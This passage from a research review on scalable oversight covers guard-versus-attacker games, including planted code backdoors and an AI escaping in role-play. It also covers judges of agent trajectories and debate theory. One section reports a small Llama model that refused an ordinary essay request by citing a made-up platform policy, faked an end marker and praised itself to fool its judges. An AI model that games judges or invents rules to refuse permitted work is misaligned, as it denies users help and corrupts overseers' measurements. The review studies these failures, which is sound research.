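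P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11. Engels and colleagues fitted curves relating a model's rating in each game to its general ability, which they measured using Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on which replies people prefer. They used the curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the attacker were 400 points ahead of the first guard in general ability. The estimates allow intermediate steps, in which a model that has passed inspection becomes the guard for a stronger one.

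| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side of a question | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other games partly because a judge who guesses at random would be right half the time, while a guard that acts at random in the other games would almost never win. All the estimates get worse as the gap grows, although debate's cannot fall much further.

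The estimate for Backdoor Code is the most relevant to coding agents and also shows how speculative these estimates are. The attacker had to change a working program so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong output on an input of the attacker's choice. Even the strongest attackers won only about half of their games against the weakest guards, so an estimate of 10% for the guard must come from extrapolating the fitted lines beyond the models tested. The lines may also not measure how well attackers hide backdoors. More capable attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but they were no better at hiding the working ones from the guard.

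A chain of guards helps less than one might expect. Suppose that a guard beats an equally capable attacker 76% of the time, the final attacker is 500 points more capable than the first guard, and skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. The formula then gives these results:

| Steps in the chain | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
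| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 61% | 14% |

Smaller steps are safer, but there are more of them, and a single failure breaks the chain. Multiplying the probabilities assumes the steps are independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors in one step could make later errors more or less likely. The calculation overstates the danger of ordinary training errors, because a proposer can learn a lot from a judge that is often wrong. It fits better if one dishonest model could pass inspection and then judge its successors.

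Results at small capability gaps may not predict results at large ones. In Engels and colleagues' theory, skill in a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises, then levels off once further ability no longer helps. Their estimates ignore the final levelling off. Kirchner and colleagues found something like the lower limit when their training became unstable with very small verifiers. Levelling off can also favour the overseer. Even a very capable opponent can't beat a perfect player at noughts and crosses, and a sound proof checker rejects an invalid proof from any prover. An experiment with one judge and one proposer can't show which of these patterns applies. Experimenters would have to repeat it with several gaps and measure how quickly the judge's performance falls.

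### Judging what someone did on a computer

The best evidence on judging long trajectories outside code comes from Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHORIZON*. They studied tasks such as designing a logo or updating a project board, where no simple program can check the result. To get trajectories whose correctness they knew, they asked people to write pairs of similar instructions and record themselves carrying out each one. A recording should be a success when paired with its own instruction and a failure when paired with the other. In one mismatched pair, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, recolouring it and exporting the finished design without difficulty.

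Reviewers checked the labels and discarded 327 of the 850 supposed successes because they could not resolve concerns about them. This left 523 successes and 850 failures, with a median length of 121 steps. Even when people design a task and carry it out themselves, it can be hard to establish that they did what the instruction said.

The judges saw screenshots and a log of actions. Some received the whole record at once, while others could search it with tools. The table shows results for 528 harder cases, which Lù and colleagues selected using the mistakes of three other models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two middle columns, so guessing scores 50%.

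| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5, whole record | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, whole record | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

Tools helped GPT-5.5 and hurt Qwen, which fits the mixed results from giving code patch reviewers more evidence. Several smaller judges did little better than guessing. On the easier cases, GPT-5.5 with tools reached 92.6%. Newer models would probably do better.

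Suppose 950 of an agent's 1,000 runs are good and GPT-5.5 makes errors at the same rates as on the harder cases. GPT-5.5 would let through 5 of the 50 bad runs, which may be tolerable, but it would also reject 268 good ones. Only about one in seven of the runs it rejected would actually be bad.

The judges were worst at identifying bad side effects, where the person reached the goal but also did something harmful or unwanted. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 approved a recording in which someone updated a project's status as requested and then announced the change in a company-wide channel, which the instruction had not asked for. Anyone who checks only that the requested result exists will miss this kind of error.

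The benchmark resembles the planted bugs used to test code reviewers. Swapping the instructions gives reliable labels, but all of the failures are near misses, whereas real agents also get stuck, crash or gradually lose track of the task. The people in the recordings were also doing exactly what they were asked to do, so nobody was trying to hide anything from the judge. The judge would probably do worse with a deceptive agent.

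### Training on fuzzy tasks with judges that reason

A judge used in training also has to stay accurate while a model learns to get higher scores from it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests, including creative writing, that have no answer key. A strong model, gpt-oss-120b, scored replies from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen judges to imitate its scores, then used those judges to reward other models. In that second stage, the strong model was used only to measure the results.

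Judges that scored without reasoning first were easy to hack. Models trained with them eventually received nearly perfect scores from them, while the scores the strong model gave those models rose and then fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, because models trained with them also received good scores from the strong model.

Liu and colleagues then read the replies. One user had asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. A small Llama model refused, claiming that a platform policy forbade it to write essays. It then wrote a fake marker for the end of its reply, praised itself for refusing correctly, and made up a policy that banned the request. It used the same strategy in all the roughly 100 replies they inspected. The trick still worked after the strong model's instructions were rewritten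 to warn about it.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares replies. On creative writing, the Llama model beat the benchmark's reference model about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that a small model had become an excellent writer.

To study debate on fuzzy tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful model, kept out of training, as a substitute for the answer key. Liu and colleagues had such a model. It detected the hacking of judges that did not reason but missed the hacking of judges that did, perhaps partly because the reasoning judges had learned from the strong model's reasoning and inherited its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges only on the strong model's scores, it detected the hacking again. But inherited weaknesses cannot be the whole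 explanation, because GPT-4.1 had no part in the training and was fooled anyway. People would need to check a substitute key regularly. In this case, they could see what was wrong as soon as they read a reply.

The episode also supports using mathematics as a testbed, because the DeepMind proposer that impersonated its judge had learned a very similar trick. A developer who had seen that trick in mathematics would have known what to look for in creative writing. However, the creative writing experiment had no critic, so it does not show whether debate would have prevented the trick on a fuzzy task.

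### What debate theory assumes about the judge

The theory of debate offers a different kind of argument for transfer, since its proofs do not depend on the subject of the debate, though they do depend on the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a debate about a large pull request. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value, and the proposer traces the function step by step. The critic then disputes one step, which calls a library, and the proposer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system uses a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the pull request.

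The proofs treat the judge as an oracle whose answers to questions of this size count as the truth. They show how a few small judgements can settle a large question, but they assume the small judgements are right. That assumption is reasonable for a library version or a line of algebra. Whether a message would offend a customer is also a small question, but two sensible people may answer it differently. Guo and colleagues' idea of a groundable requirement draws the same distinction, since a debate that ends on a claim nobody can check independently has not made the judge's task much easier.

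A correct oracle is also not enough if the critic cannot find the false claim. For example, a proposer might claim that the product of two huge primes has no factors other than 1 and itself, then divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. Both debaters can quickly check that the number is not prime, so they know that one of the claims about the ranges must be false, but neither can work out which one. Prover-estimator debate was meant to solve this problem.

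*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by limiting how much an argument may depend on any one claim. Suppose a proposer says a statistical method is sound because 66 of 99 published papers support it. If most of the papers do not, at least 17 of the 66 claims are false, and a critic who checks one at random has about a 26% chance of finding a false one. If the proposer had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim could reverse the conclusion, and the critic would have only a 2% chance of finding it. The protocol lets the critic win by showing that an argument is this sensitive to a single claim.

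They measure sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is the inverse of the critic's guaranteed chance. An argument supported by two thirds of its claims, as in the first case, has a ρ of about 4. When the debate goes down through d levels of smaller claims, the critic catches a false conclusion with a probability of at least

1 ÷ ρᵈ

With a ρ of 4 and three levels, each repetition has a 1 in 64 chance of catching the error, so about 290 repetitions would catch it with 99% probability. Checking everything would require examining 99³, or 970,299, claims. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate gives. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask the judge questions.

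The conclusion that an agent's work is acceptable is often very sensitive to single errors. A program is correct only if every part is correct, and a run of 121 steps is harmless only if every step is. If one step is bad and nobody can tell which, checking one step at random has a 1 in 121 chance of finding it. The proposer can sometimes restructure the argument, for instance by supplying many overlapping tests so that it doesn't depend on any single test. This will be easier for the claim that a refund function works than for the claim that the agent did nothing else.

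The theory also barely covers judges that are sometimes wrong. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters who learn what is true only from the judge's verdicts. They constructed problems on which a learner can keep its mistakes to d or fewer if the judge is always right. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, however, any learner's mistakes will grow in proportion to k × d. When d is large, each wrong verdict can therefore cause many more mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, by contrast, the learner's error rate can eventually fall to about the rate of wrong labels.

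They also found a problem on which two opposing debaters, each playing well by a natural standard, can be wrong half the time forever, while two that cooperate make at most one mistake. These two results show that a mostly reliable judge may not produce a mostly reliable model. But both concern specially constructed problems, and the DeepMind proposer improved even though its judge made many errors. An experiment on mathematics could measure how much a judge's errors harm the model by deliberately reversing some of the judge's verdicts.

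### Tasks that lie in between

Experimenters could bring testbeds closer to open-world work by adding its missing features one at a time. For example, Elasky and colleagues proposed grading mathematics with rubrics. In the counting example above, the critic's objection to the 34 would then earn credit, and the judge would not have to redo the count. Rubrics would thus add a feature of most professional work, where sound reasoning matters in its own right. Li and colleagues point to a similar existing setup, in which the developers of DeepSeekMath-V2 had one model criticise proofs and another criticise the criticisms.

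The rubric would have to stay hidden from the judge and out of training. Liu and colleagues gave one of their judges rubrics that the strong model had written for each request. That judge's scores agreed more closely with the strong model's, but the models trained against it still hacked it. Rubrics are also expensive, and mathematics graded this way still involves no actions or third parties.

Debates over agent trajectories would restore both of those, along with the length of the record. Kenton and colleagues expect oversight methods to be most needed for long records, including coding agents' trajectories. The swapped instructions in *AGENTHORIZON* could supply the labels. A proposer would argue that a recording satisfies the instruction, and a critic would point to the step that breaks it. The judge would then need only one screenshot to see whether the shape is a triangle. Lù and colleagues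 tested judges without critics, so nobody knows yet whether this would help. A harder test would use the agents' own runs in a copy of a real system, with some agents rewarded for hiding a side effect. The copy would let experimenters record every change the agent made, which is often impossible in a real shop.

Some tasks have no answer key today but will have one later. Time will show whether a forecast was right, or whether a plan for moving the refund system to a new payment company worked or led to complaints. Experimenters could record a judge's verdict when the agent proposes the plan, then score that verdict months later against what happened. This would also count consequences that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI and Anthropic already use reverts and incidents in this way to evaluate code review.

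Such outcomes arrive slowly and depend partly on luck, since a bad plan may succeed and a good one may fail. If the judge rejects a plan, the shop never learns what the plan would have done, so it eventually discovers false acceptances but not false rejections. To find false rejections, the shop could carry out a few randomly chosen rejected plans, as long as it could reverse them. For irreversible actions, outcomes arrive too late to protect anyone, and experimenters would have to rely on records of past decisions, which the model may already have seen in training.
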